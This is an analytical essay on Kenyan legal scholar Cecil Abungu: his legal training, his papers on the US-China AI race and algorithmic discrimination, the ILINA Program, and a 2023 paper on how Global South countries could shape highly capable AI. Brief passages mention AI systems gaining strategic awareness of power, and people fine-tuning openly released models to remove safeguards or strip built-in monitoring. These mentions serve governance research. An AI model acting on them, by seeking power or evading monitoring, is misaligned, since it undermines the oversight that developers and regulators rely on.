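# Cecil Abungu: his career and work on AI governance and existential risk

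## Legal training and a prize-winning paper on the US-China AI race, to 2020

Cecil Yongo Abungu is a Kenyan legal scholar who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), especially its most extreme risks. He studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard, is a PhD student at the University of Cambridge, and coordinates the ILINA Program, an organisation where Africans study, research and act on AI safety. His staff profile at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) lists his recent subjects as liability for highly capable AI, the role of Global South countries in governing catastrophic AI risk, and discrimination by algorithms. His profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) adds traditional African thought on the long-term future.

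Abungu came to the subject of AI catastrophe from a law school in Nairobi. Most people who write about it, like most people who build advanced AI, live in the United States, Britain, Europe or China. Much of his work is about what other countries stand to lose from the technology and what they could do about it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human wellbeing on a global scale, and writers differ on whether the term includes extinction. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe under either definition, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered. Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. Longtermists are particularly concerned about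 extinction because it would prevent every later generation from existing as well as killing the present one, but people who aren't longtermists can also worry about a disaster that might come within a few decades.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals at odds with human values or with what its developers intended. Engineers try to prevent misalignment in the system itself. AI governance relies on laws, standards, institutions and informal norms to shape how companies and states develop and use AI. Lawyers have more to offer here, since they can ask who must test a system, who may stop its release and who pays if it does damage. The Global South is a loose name for the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The list of countries varies, and Abungu's own papers differ on whether to include Singapore.

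### Strathmore, Harvard and the law journals

Abungu earned an undergraduate law degree (LL.B.) at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and a master's degree in law (LL.M.) at Harvard Law School. His published biographies don't give the year of either degree. He held both by May 2021, when Strathmore Law School (2021), reporting on a research seminar, introduced him as one of its teaching fellows.

*Building an African Academic Law Journal* (Yongo, 2018) is a short essay on the early history of the Strathmore Law Review, signed "Cecil Yongo". The note on the author describes him as the Review's founding editor-in-chief from 2014 to 2016. The name and the school make it very likely that this is Abungu. Only students run the Review, so he was probably an undergraduate in Nairobi for most of that time. Strathmore Law Review's *About the Journal* gives 2016 as the founding year, but work on the Review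 could still have begun in 2014. According to the essay, the Review was entering its third annual volume in 2018, so the first would have come out in 2016, after a long preparation.

The five student editors on the first board had to decide whether to use peer review, how to recruit, and how to give prospective authors enough confidence to submit. The Review now has its student editors judge submissions without knowing who wrote them, and it accepts African legal scholarship from anyone between undergraduate and master's level. Yongo's essay explains the principles behind the early decisions and offers the lessons to others who run law journals on African issues. Abungu was also, at some point, assistant editor-in-chief of the Strathmore Law Journal, a separate publication at the same university with academics among its editors. He had therefore spent years helping other African scholars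 publish before he began to coordinate an African research programme on AI.

His own early articles were on constitutional law and comparative law, the study of how different legal systems deal with the same problem. In May 2019, again as Cecil Yongo, he published "Constitutional Interpretation of Rights and Court Powers in Kenya" in the *African Journal of International and Comparative Law* (contents listed by dipublico, 2019). Kenya's 2010 constitution requires judges to prefer the reading of a right that most favours its enforcement, and it gives the High Court a wide choice of remedies. Kenyan lawyers therefore have to ask how generously a court should read a right and what it may then order a government to do. The article's title covers both questions, and its subtitle includes the phrase "a more nuanced understanding".

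Strathmore Law School credited him with work in two more journals, the Chinese Journal of Comparative Law and the Vienna Journal on International Constitutional Law, without naming the articles. In 2021 the Chinese journal published his prize-winning paper on AI in the United States and China. The law school also announced a piece for 2021 in the Harvard National Security Journal. It is unclear whether that piece was published or what its title was.

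He continued this line of work after he had started on AI. In 2022, Khalil Badbess and Abungu published "The normative and constitutional requirements of contractual transparency" in the Kabarak Journal of Law and Ethics. The article discusses the openness that constitutional law and wider principle demand of contracts for Kenya's infrastructure projects with China and the United States, the two countries Abungu had compared in his earliest traceable work on AI.

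### The paper on democratic culture

That work was "Democratic Culture and the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States and China", which won the 2020 Student Paper Award of RAILS, the Robotics and AI Law Society, a German association. The student prize suggests that he wrote it during or close to his time at Harvard, though no source confirms this. Abungu summarised the argument on the society's blog in *How Democratic Culture Is Affecting the US-China Race to Develop AI*, which gives the paper's thesis, main reasons and conclusion, but little of its evidence. The full paper appeared in 2021 in the Chinese Journal of Comparative Law, with "the USA" in place of "the United States" in its title.

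In the paper, Abungu criticizes what he called the disadvantage thesis, the claim that democratic culture puts the United States behind China in developing AI because it hinders decisive and coordinated action. He attributed the thesis to AI analysts such as Kai-Fu Lee (the summary misprints the surname as "Cheng"), the investor whose 2018 book *AI Superpowers* had reached many influential readers. He found it more worrying that American policymakers increasingly shared the view, and that technology executives kept telling Congress that any serious regulation of their companies might give China an advantage.

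Similar warnings continued after the award. *AI Cold War with China?*, by Xue and Guo, quotes Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, as saying in 2021 that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Schmidt wanted government and industry to intervene actively.

Schmidt wanted the American government to do more about AI, while the executives wanted it to regulate them less, and both could cite China in support. This difference limits how much Abungu's paper can settle, because evidence that a democracy can act decisively when it has to would address only Schmidt's complaint. It would leave open whether a particular rule slows down a particular company.

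In Abungu's account, culture could affect technology through law. He used "democratic culture" to mean chiefly people's attitudes towards how a society settles its large, shared demands. Those attitudes influence how a country uses law, which in turn affects the factors that AI development depends on. These include what he called technical factors, such as computing power and data collection, and ecosystem factors, which are the training and skill of the workforce, the scale of research, and how easily people adopt new tools. He included individualism in this account because a country's understanding of the individual shapes its privacy law, which limits what data anyone may collect. That understanding also affects what people expect the state to do, or to leave alone, in building up skills and research.

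Abungu used this framework to ask at each point whether American culture slows the United States down. On policymaking, he argued that the evidence contradicts the claim of slower action, although the summary does not include that evidence. He granted that the country can seem to struggle to match China's speed in carrying out decisions when citizens and interest groups take part and raise problems that officials and companies have missed. He also called the preoccupation with pace "incredibly myopic". In his view, AI development should include more than speed, and democratic culture both spurs innovation and explains why Americans pay more attention to safety and ethics than China does.

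These replies are independent of each other. If American policy is no slower, there is no need to argue that speed is overrated. The charge of myopia matters only to a reader who still thinks there is a delay, and that reader has a good answer to it. In a contest for military or economic power, having the stronger system first is what counts, and American caution protects no one from a careless system built elsewhere. If Abungu is right that democratic culture makes the United States more careful than China, then anyone who fears an AI disaster has a reason to want the United States ahead, and therefore to mind the delay.

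This seems to be the strongest reply to the paper, and it uses one of Abungu's own premises against him. But it assumes that the United States could hurry without losing the habit of open argument that, on his account, makes it careful. If companies escape regulation because China is close behind, the country that wins the race may no longer be the careful one. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much time public deliberation takes and whether talk about safety changes what companies build. The summary gives no measure of either.

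The claim that democratic culture spurs innovation needs more support than he gives it there. The United States in 2020 also had rich investors, strong universities, a leading chip-design industry and a steady inflow of foreign researchers, any of which might explain its success in AI regardless of its political culture. Xue and Guo share some of his emphasis on ethics, and subtitled their essay "The Advantage of Public Conversations about Ethics". *China and the U.S. AI Race* (2025), a Duke University thesis, complicates the argument for both sides. It questions the usual contrast between a state-centric China and a laissez-faire United States and points to areas where the two might converge. If the two countries govern AI in similar ways, there is less difference between them for democratic culture to explain, whether as a handicap or as a source of caution.

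Abungu conceded the most on data. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, so a country whose companies and government can gather more personal information has more to train them on. He accepted that American individualism keeps privacy law from allowing collection on China's scale. But he held that this gives China only a qualified advantage and may even be "a blessing in disguise" for the United States.

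He argues in part that the amount of data a system needs depends on its task. He is right, since a program can learn to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, with no records of human games. But this shows only that China's advantage is uneven, and the systems that do need a lot of personal data, such as face recognition, may be ones that governments care about very much.

He also drew on Yanni Alexander Loukissas, whose book *All Data Are Local* argues that data are shaped by the place and the people that produced them. A medical tool trained on patients in Shanghai may do badly in Chicago, so a huge Chinese dataset gives China less of an advantage abroad than its size suggests, though the advantage at home remains. American data are likewise less useful in China.

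His last argument about data is that scarcity has made Americans inventive, as in their research on synthetic datasets, which computers generate to replace records collected from people. This is the weakest of the three as an argument about a race, because once researchers publish a method for making synthetic data, Chinese teams can use it too, on top of their larger stock of real data. The argument would be stronger if American researchers kept their lead in such methods, but the summary gives no reason to expect this.

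Later events supported him on one point. The large language models that came to dominate AI after 2020 were trained mainly on text from the public web, which American privacy norms did little to restrict. The personal records that China could collect freely mattered less to them. But the models also needed enormous amounts of text, so they are not an example of AI that needs little data.

Abungu concluded that the American disadvantage is "at worst inexistent and at best negligible", and that the country has no reason to sacrifice its democratic culture for the sake of AI. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the qualified advantage in data that he had just allowed China. The second doesn't depend on it, because a country could reasonably accept slower AI development rather than give up public argument and privacy, which people value for reasons unrelated to AI. The summary defends democratic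 culture almost entirely by its effects on AI, which makes the defence more vulnerable than necessary to new evidence about China.

The summary mentions safety, alongside ethics, as something a democratic public presses for, but it does not mention extinction or global catastrophe. However, the biographical note beneath it already describes Abungu as a research affiliate of the Legal Priorities Project, working on longtermism and AI risk. Searches under both forms of his name found no interview or talk in which he explains how he came to those subjects.

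## The Legal Priorities Project and discrimination by algorithms, 2020 to 2022

Abungu's earliest dated connection with organised research on AI risk is a 2020 summer fellowship at the Legal Priorities Project, a small organisation whose aim was to get legal scholars to work on the world's most pressing problems. The idea came from a group at Harvard Law School interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Christoph Winter led the project when it was announced in August 2020, and its other founders were Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett. They reasoned as longtermists and had chosen to focus on advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions.

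In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project had the equivalent of about six full-time staff, spent about $1.1 million and was already moving towards AI risk, according to its *Annual Report 2022*. It later dropped its other subjects and became the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) because, as LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* explains, it had decided that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time. The name most likely changed in the winter of 2023 to 2024. A post listed on the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* page still linked to the old website on 28 November 2023, and by 7 February 2024 LawAI was advertising a fellowship as "formerly the Legal Priorities Project".

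In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Discrimination in Developing Countries* (2022), Abungu credits the 2020 fellowship with making the article possible. He thanks Winter, O'Keefe, Martínez, Sandhini Agarwal and Ameen Jauhar for comments, and Peacela Atim for research assistance. He worked on AI risk and longtermism as an affiliate of the project, a post he held alongside his Strathmore teaching fellowship. The article's subject is a little surprising given that work, because it is about people whom software may already be treating unfairly and doesn't discuss extinction or the far future, and no source explains why he chose it.

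He later held another fellowship, at LawAI, where O'Keefe mentored him. LawAI's profile of him describes his project as a study of how to govern AI to address the core issues behind its safety, security and ethical risks. The profile gives no date, but it lists him as a Cambridge PhD, which suggests he had at least started his doctorate by then.

### How a model discriminates, and why it is hard to prove

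The article appeared in volume 13 of the Journal of Law, Technology & the Internet. Abungu asks how developing countries can keep decision-making software from discriminating unlawfully in ways that almost nobody could prevent or prove. Discrimination law covers protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or disability, that decision-makers may not hold against them. Disparate treatment, or direct discrimination, means basing a decision on that characteristic, openly or through a proxy. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means applying an apparently neutral rule that hurts a protected group much more than others, without an acceptable justification.

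A machine-learning system uses past data to derive a model, which is a rule for deciding new cases. Abungu describes three points at which bias can enter. The first is modelling, when designers add assumptions about what a good rule looks like because many rules may fit the same data. For example, an employer who wants software to identify good employees has to define "good", and the definition may carry a prejudice. The second is training, when the model learns from records that reflect past injustice. The third is use, when a company runs a model it built for one country in another without careful adjustment.

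Removing ethnicity or sex from the data does not solve the problem, because the model can infer them from the remaining data. Abungu draws on the legal scholar Talia Gillis to add that a model that could not tell groups apart might increase disparities. It would have to treat a given fact the same way for the most privileged and the most marginalised applicants, even where the fact means different things for each.

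Most legal systems expect a claimant to show at least a significant correlation between a protected characteristic and the decision, or between a specific policy and its unequal effect. Abungu argues that this is nearly impossible with a complex model, because it combines its inputs in ways that outsiders can't untangle, and some models keep changing as new data come in. Even if a claimant proves disparate impact, the company can justify its model as efficient, and in many countries the claimant must then propose an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less harm.

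He overstates the first difficulty somewhat. A claimant who alleges disparate impact does not always have to identify the input that caused it, because she may be able to challenge the whole model as the policy. American employment law allows this when nobody can separate the elements of a decision process for analysis. Her case then depends on figures showing how the model's decisions affect different groups.

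In a hypothetical case, a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 42% from another, in a country that publishes no group statistics. The second rate is 70% of the first. A common American rule of thumb treats anything below 80% as a warning sign, so a regulator who saw both rates would have reason to investigate. But a woman from the second group sees only her own refusal. She can't prove disparate treatment, because the lender never asked for her ethnicity and she can't show that the model inferred it from her phone records. Her claim of disparate impact also fails, because she must first show the difference in approval rates, and she has neither the lender's figures nor public statistics to use instead.

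If an employee leaked the two rates, she would get past that step. The lender would reply that its model predicts repayment, and she would have to describe a fairer model that predicts about as well, without having seen the existing one. She also could not tell whether the model had widened the gap between the rates, which is now 18 percentage points. The earlier gap would have been 25 points if human loan officers had approved 55% and 30% (again invented), but 8 points if they had approved 58% and 50%.

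### Checks on the model, and what they need

Researchers have proposed ways to detect discrimination without relying on the person harmed to find it. Some checks happen before anyone runs the model. An auditor can translate a rule against discrimination into a formal property or a formula and test the code or the training data against it. Kleinberg and colleagues, in a paper that Abungu relies on heavily, would require designers to keep detailed records of the outcome they chose for the model to predict, the inputs they gave it and how they trained it. Abungu thinks these checks are useful but limited, because people disagree about how much bias amounts to discrimination and reading code reveals little about how a model will behave with real applicants.

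He puts more hope in what he calls ex post scrutiny, which means running the model and examining its decisions. This can be done before the model has harmed anyone. Gillis and Jann Spiess propose a "discrimination stress test", in which a regulator runs the model on a hypothetical population and looks at how each group fares. FairTest, a toolkit from 2017, searches for strong correlations between a model's output and people's protected characteristics. Another method, from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, compares how often a model wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts people in each group. An auditor who finds a problem can demand a redesign. Models that change constantly are harder to audit, since a review may be out of date by the time it is finished. Abungu writes that there seems to be a consensus in favour of checking outcomes, but the only support he cites is a web page by the consultancy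 PwC.

Abungu writes that all of these methods depend on three foundations: a culture of transparency, with regular statistics on disparities between groups; non-government actors who pay attention to algorithms; and an active regulator.

His best evidence comes from cases in rich countries. The American news organisation ProPublica compared the risk scores that a program called COMPAS had given to about 10,000 criminal defendants with their reoffending over two years. It could do so because it obtained the data under Florida's open-records law. In Britain, the non-profit Foxglove and a migrants' rights group sued over an algorithm that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. The tool seems to have come to light only because officials showed it to lawyers visiting a processing centre. The claimants relied on existing statistics and on what the Home Office disclosed before the hearing,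 and the Home Office abandoned the tool before a court could rule. Regulators matter because, unlike courts, they can start an inquiry before a victim sues. American housing officials, for example, took action against Facebook because advertisers could hide housing listings from protected groups.

Abungu then looked for the same foundations in Kenya, India, Nigeria, South Africa and the Philippines. For each country, an annexure covers the use of algorithms, the policing of discrimination, civil society's attention, public access to records and the available statistics.

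| Country | Algorithms in use | Access to public records in practice | Statistics on group disparities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya | Phone-based credit scoring; plans for allocating public housing | Offices ignore most requests or refuse them after long delays | One-off reports that don't track change |
| India | Credit scoring, predictive policing, predicting school dropouts | No proof of a culture of transparency | No entry |
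| Nigeria | Credit scoring | Few replies; court orders are hard to enforce | Mostly one-off reports |
| South Africa | Predictive policing | Anything from full disclosure to silence | Sex and race only |
| The Philippines | Credit scoring | Varies by agency | Yearly figures on women and men; frequent studies of ethnic inequality |

All five countries prohibit discrimination and have a human rights commission or similar body, but Abungu found no evidence that any of these bodies actively looks for discrimination. He also found no non-government group in any of the five that was especially attentive to algorithms. He expects the same is true of most developing countries, because their governance problems and social and economic conditions are similar.

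The evidence in the annexure is more mixed than that summary. The Philippines has some of the statistics he wants. South Africa's equality courts accept cases from commissions and from people acting in the public interest, so the burden there does not fall only on the person harmed. The verdict on India is hard to accept, since Indians file millions of requests a year under the country's Right to Information Act. The finding of "no evidence" of watchful outsiders is also weak, because he doesn't explain how he searched for them and his own footnotes cite critical articles on predictive policing in India and South Africa. Nor does he explain why he chose these five countries. Still, they are among the larger and better-resourced developing countries, and if they struggle to audit a credit model, many poorer ones probably will too.

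Abungu wants national statistics offices and the companies that use algorithms to publish regular analyses by group. He would also require companies to disclose how their tools work and show that they designed them for local conditions, and he would consider no longer requiring claimants to propose an alternative model. He would leave enforcement mainly to government agencies, because human rights commissions rarely have enough money. But in several of his examples the state itself runs the algorithm, and an agency under the same government may be reluctant to investigate the police or the housing ministry. An independent commission, even an underfunded one, might be better for those cases.

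### Rutenberg's reply

Abungu presented the paper at Strathmore on 11 May 2021, before its publication. Isaac Rutenberg, then director of the university's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), responded. According to the student moderator's account for Strathmore Law School, Rutenberg said that algorithms may discriminate on a greater scale than people do, but that this is not necessarily worse, only easier to identify. He added that pointing out discrimination is not the same as preventing it, and asked who writes the algorithms and what biases they bring from their own setting.

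Rutenberg is right that a model can be easier to examine than a person. An auditor can submit the same loan application a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which nobody could do with a loan officer. But this helps only someone who has access to the model. The rejected applicant in the example above can identify nothing, yet most of these countries leave the burden of suing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar argument, that human decisions are more opaque than algorithmic ones. In the published article, Abungu grants this some truth but answers that courts have developed ways of assessing human decisions that do not work on models, and that the scale is a serious concern in itself. The point about scale seems sound for lending. If one prejudiced officer turns an applicant away, she can try another branch, but that won't help her if every branch uses the same model.

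The remark about prevention is harder to answer, because statistics and watchdogs can expose a biased model but can't make a company withdraw it. The regulator is the only one of Abungu's three foundations that might have that power, so his proposal depends on it more than on the other two, though he lists all three as equals.

### Kenya since the article

Kenya already had part of such a regulator. Its Data Protection Act of 2019, which the annexure does not mention, created a data commissioner and lets people ask for a new decision when a significant decision about them was fully automated. In September 2023 the commissioner fined the company behind two loan apps almost three million shillings after people complained of threatening messages and calls. But that case concerned the misuse of contact details, and a new decision on one loan would not show how the model treats a whole group.

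The AI Bill 2026 would go further. CIPIT says it would set up an independent AI Commissioner with power to audit systems, demand records and impose fines. Companies would have to assess risks and effects on human rights before using a system. Failing to assess a high-risk system could bring a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both. The commissioner could ask the lender in the example for its approval rates without the rejected applicant having to prove anything first.

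But the bill is not yet law, and CIPIT finds it underdeveloped. It lacks clear criteria for sorting systems by risk and takes too little account of how Kenyans already use AI, so it may be unclear whether a phone-based credit model counts as high-risk. CIPIT also questions the need for a new office when the data commissioner might do the job. CIPIT's summary of the bill mentions no duty to publish outcomes by group, which the applicant needed most. Privacy law makes this gap harder to fill, because Kenya treats ethnic origin as sensitive data and a careful lender may avoid recording it. There would then be no approval rates by ethnicity for the commissioner to demand. Outsiders, including CIPIT, now pay attention to AI law in Kenya, but testing a lender's model is much harder than commenting on a bill.

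Abungu's 2022 article with Badbess on infrastructure contracts also concerns what the public can find out. It examines the Standard Gauge Railway and the expansion of the Mombasa–Nairobi highway, which the editors of the *Kabarak Journal of Law and Ethics* place among the projects that cost Kenyan taxpayers the most. The secrecy around these projects is relevant to the constitutional right of access to information, which Kenyan offices often fail to honour, according to the discrimination article.

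## Cambridge, the ILINA Program and the 2023 paper on Global South influence

Abungu was a visiting researcher at CSER, the Cambridge research centre, by July 2022. The date comes from *ftx grants*, a copy of the grants list of the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Every entry has the same date, so it probably marks when someone compiled the list, and he may have arrived earlier. He later became a research affiliate of CSER and a PhD student at the university. None of his public profiles gives the year he began the doctorate or his thesis subject. According to his CSER profile, he also lectured at Strathmore Law School and advised the AI Futures Fellowship, which some of his former students have joined.

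The fund recommended $160,000 for him to write and publish a book on "longtermist currents in historical African thought". Most writing on longtermism comes from philosophers in Britain and the United States, and the book might have shown that concern for distant generations has African roots too. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and it is unclear whether he received the money. He doesn't seem to have published the book or given a paper or talk on the subject, although his CSER profile lists it.

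### The ILINA Program

ILINA probably began in 2022, since in 2024 it invited applications for a seminar and fellowship that it had run "for the last 2 years" (ILINA Program, 2024). Abungu had tried something similar in 2021, when the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund gave him $5,000 towards a course on effective altruism for "privileged African university students", according to *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021). Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, later recommended $294,000 for him to organise a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. Its undated notice doesn't name ILINA, but the description fits.

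In 2024 the ILINA Program offered undergraduates a 12-week seminar, in Nairobi or online. Recent graduates attended the same seminar and then spent about three months on a research project, with a mentor and a payment of $3,500. They could choose AI governance, technical alignment, pandemics or animal welfare. The program's *2024 ILINA Fellowship* gives the expected growth of intensive farming in Africa as the reason for including animal welfare.

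The programme has since narrowed to AI. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* sought research on how to make Global South governments more concerned about existential risk, and on how those governments could influence AI development. For 2026, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas, including African AI policy, the influence of European AI law, whistleblower protection and liability for harm. Research in several of these areas would be useful to an African ministry even if it thought extinction far-fetched. One of the seven is identifying harms specific to the Global South that would not occur without the most advanced AI.

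ILINA has also tried to pay better. A funding request for the *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, proposed $12,000 for each fellow, and a grantmaker there approved it. The request cites ILINA's "creditable record" of getting Africans into work on AI risk but gives no numbers. Alumni have gone on to the research fellowship at GovAI, a British AI governance centre, among other places. ILINA's home page, *ilinaprogram.org*, links to two Brookings Institution articles, one about building AI safety capacity in African regions and the other about whether openly available AI makes African countries safer. It also links to Abungu's later work on why Global South countries should care about highly capable AI.

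### The bystander assumption

Abungu wrote *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), an early ILINA paper, with two of the programme's researchers, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan, as equal authors. They challenged an assumption they saw behind most work on AI catastrophe, that Global South countries can play only a marginal part in preventing one. As an example of the field's priorities, they cited a hiring round in which Open Philanthropy preferred governance specialists in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China.

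The paper takes its definition of highly capable AI from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Such a system outperforms the best humans at high-level tasks, makes and carries out plans using a model of the real world, and has strategic awareness, meaning that it understands what it could gain by acquiring power over people and its surroundings. A chess program meets none of these conditions, because its skill and plans are limited to chess. The paper does not argue that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe, but asks readers to accept this as plausible and to consider where such a system might come from.

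The 2023 paper claimed that Global South countries could have influence in four ways. They could host the computers that train an AI system, supply the people who rate its answers, be home to developers who modify an openly released model, or shape international rules. In each case, the authors had to show that these countries could make a difference that the United States or China could not make without them.

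### Where companies train models

Developers have made AI more capable largely by using more computing power and data, so a country that hosts enough computing power can inspect a training run or attach conditions to it. Abungu and colleagues began with India, which had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. The fastest, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world in 2023, and the American chip company Nvidia had agreed with India's Reliance Industries to build something more powerful. The authors thought national pride and continued access to the best chips made it "fairly likely" that some Global South countries would be able to train highly capable AI.

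AIRAWAT was further behind the leading companies than its world ranking suggests. Its builders rate it at about 200 petaflops for AI work, or 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released that year, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have taken AIRAWAT more than three years even at full speed. Access to chips also proved less secure than the authors expected. In January 2025 the American government announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries, including India, could import. The next administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply, but the episode showed that Washington could impose such limits.

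The authors had stronger evidence about data centres that foreign companies own or rent. They cited an estimate that a site needed at least 10 megawatts to host an AI supercomputer, and that only 325 to 1,400 of the world's data centres were that large. To show that some were in the Global South, they noted that a 10-megawatt solar farm served Amazon's data centre in South Africa and that Microsoft had a 60-megawatt solar project in Singapore.

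Neither figure measures a data centre. A solar farm's capacity is its output in strong sun. A good site might average a quarter of that over a year, so Amazon's farm would supply around 2.5 megawatts. The data centre could draw much more from the grid, or the company could have bought more solar power than it used there. The authors had better evidence from Singapore, which awarded 80 megawatts of new data centre capacity to four operators, including Microsoft. An equal share would be 20 megawatts, twice the threshold.

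But the threshold has risen. American companies are now building single AI sites of a gigawatt or more, a hundred times the size the authors had in mind, and nobody would train a leading model in a 20-megawatt building in Singapore. The argument still applies to India. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion investment over five years in an AI hub at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, including a gigawatt-scale data centre campus. The Indian government has also gathered more than 38,000 AI chips for local developers, but they are spread across several providers, and a large training run needs closely connected chips. Google may use the new campus mainly to run finished models for Indian customers, in which case it would give India little control over training.

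Companies can train a model far from their offices, although the chips usually need to be near each other because they exchange huge amounts of data during training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa and technically could have done so in India. The authors also suggested that laws requiring data to stay within a country might force companies to train models there. They cited a study that found Google preferred cold places for its data centres, which counts against India and Singapore, but they expected cheap land and tax incentives to outweigh the climate.

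They proposed that India make access to public supercomputers conditional on reporting large training runs and pausing any run in which a model showed both dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment. Private owners would also have to report large runs and perhaps check their customers' identities. For American companies training abroad, they conceded that American regulation would probably remain the main control. The host country could add surprise inspections and penalties for failing to report. This role is modest, but an inspector in India might find something that an American regulator could not see. However, a company that disliked the inspections could build elsewhere, and a government competing for a $15 billion investment has good reason to be lenient.

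### People who rate the answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kind of answers human raters prefer. A developer starts with a base model trained on a large body of text, collects several of its answers to each of many prompts, and has people choose the better ones. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If raters consistently choose a polite refusal over an answer that explains how to commit a crime, the finished model will tend to refuse such requests.

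Abungu and colleagues accepted that many researchers doubt RLHF can align a highly capable system. They argued that it could still matter, because companies may keep using it for lack of a better method, and because its partial success lets them present their models as safe enough to keep developing. If much of the rating is done in Kenya, Uganda or India, the governments of those countries can regulate it.

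Their evidence that this work goes to the Global South is thin. Their main example is Sama, a San Francisco company whose Kenyan workers labelled text for OpenAI. *Time* reported that these workers tagged violent and abusive passages to train a filter, which is a different job from comparing a model's answers. For one of its main RLHF studies, OpenAI hired 40 people through two international platforms, and their nationalities are unclear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used US-based workers and others from a freelance platform for its study. The authors acknowledged these cases but still thought that significant amounts of the work went to the Global South.

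They suggested higher minimum wages for labellers, more psychological support and higher taxes on the contractors. This would help the workers and, by making RLHF more expensive, raise the cost of building highly capable AI, though probably only by a tiny amount. Sama reportedly paid Kenyan labellers about $13 to $16 a day. A company employing 1,000 people at $16 a day for 250 days would spend $4 million on wages. Doubling their pay would add another $4 million, a thousandth of the $4 billion that Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest in Anthropic. The authors admitted that rich companies might simply pay the extra cost.

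A steep enough increase might also lead a company to do less RLHF or find a cheaper substitute, which would be a problem because RLHF makes models better behaved as well as more useful. The authors assumed that no company would want to release a badly misaligned model, but companies can disagree about how much safety training is enough. Companies could also move the work to another country, unless the countries that do it acted together.

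Since 2023, substitutes for human feedback have become more important. Developers now make heavy use of ratings produced by other models and of rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. They still pay people for feedback, but more of that work goes to specialists such as doctors and programmers. The authors foresaw some of this and expected people to keep a major role alongside automated methods. They were partly right, but a Kenyan tax on routine labelling would now have even less effect on the most advanced models.

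### Openly released models

When a company releases a model openly, others can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They can then fine-tune the model, or train it further for their own purposes, at a small fraction of the original cost. Abungu and colleagues feared that if someone openly released a highly capable model, developers in India or Singapore could turn it into a misaligned model that was just as powerful.

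Some of their evidence concerns a different process, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one's answers. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, reached 92% of ChatGPT's quality in an evaluation by GPT-4. They noted that closer tests found such imitators mostly copied the stronger model's confident style but not its knowledge. They saw more promise in Orca, a small model that learned from detailed explanations as well as answers. But imitation requires only a model's outputs, so a ban on open release would not prevent it. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from a model that already has the abilities, and the main worry is that someone will use it to remove the model's safeguards.

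The authors used international rankings to show that Global South developers had the necessary skill. The 2023 Global AI Index placed Singapore third overall and India second for talent. Software developers in India contributed 24.2% of the AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, compared with 14% for those in the United States. South Africa ranked 55th in the index, Nigeria 60th and Kenya 62nd, in last place. Much of this evidence comes from Singapore, which is richer per person than most of Europe and an odd representative of the Global South, and without it the claim depends mostly on India.

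The rankings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because national capacity matters less as fine-tuning becomes cheaper and a small team in almost any country can do it. Indian developers are then one group among many, and careful regulation in India would not stop someone in Romania or Texas from modifying the same model. Good rules in India would still help by reducing the number of people who might modify it, but the company that decides whether to release the model has far more influence.

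In 2023 the authors thought the American company Meta was the most likely to keep releasing advanced models openly. They were right that open releases would continue, but the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies. A government such as Kenya's or India's that wants to influence those releases has to deal with China as well as the United States.

The authors wanted developers who fine-tune the most advanced models to assess the risks and report them to a government agency. Models as capable as the leading ones would need built-in monitoring and a controlled release, and developers would need approval if the risk was severe or very uncertain. The authors acknowledged that many governments lack the staff for this, but argued that India and Singapore run effective agencies when they care enough, as with tax. Even so, the rules would work best on established companies. A tax office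 can trace payments through banks and employers, but someone can fine-tune a model privately and post it under a false name, and anyone who downloads it may be able to remove the monitoring.

### Bargaining over international rules

The 2023 paper also argues that Global South countries have often changed international rules that richer states wanted, and could do so again without building or modifying AI. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, secured decision-making by consensus in the UN's trade and development body. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and became an influential voice for disarmament. The paper also credits the Non-Aligned Movement with making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty significantly more democratic. This is generous, since the treaty still recognises only five nuclear-weapon states and all five have kept their weapons.

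They examined two cases more closely. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, India argued that poor countries still needed fossil fuels to grow and that rich countries should cut their emissions first because they had caused most of the warming. The Paris Agreement accordingly tells developed countries to lead with absolute cuts across their economies and only encourages developing countries to move towards them.

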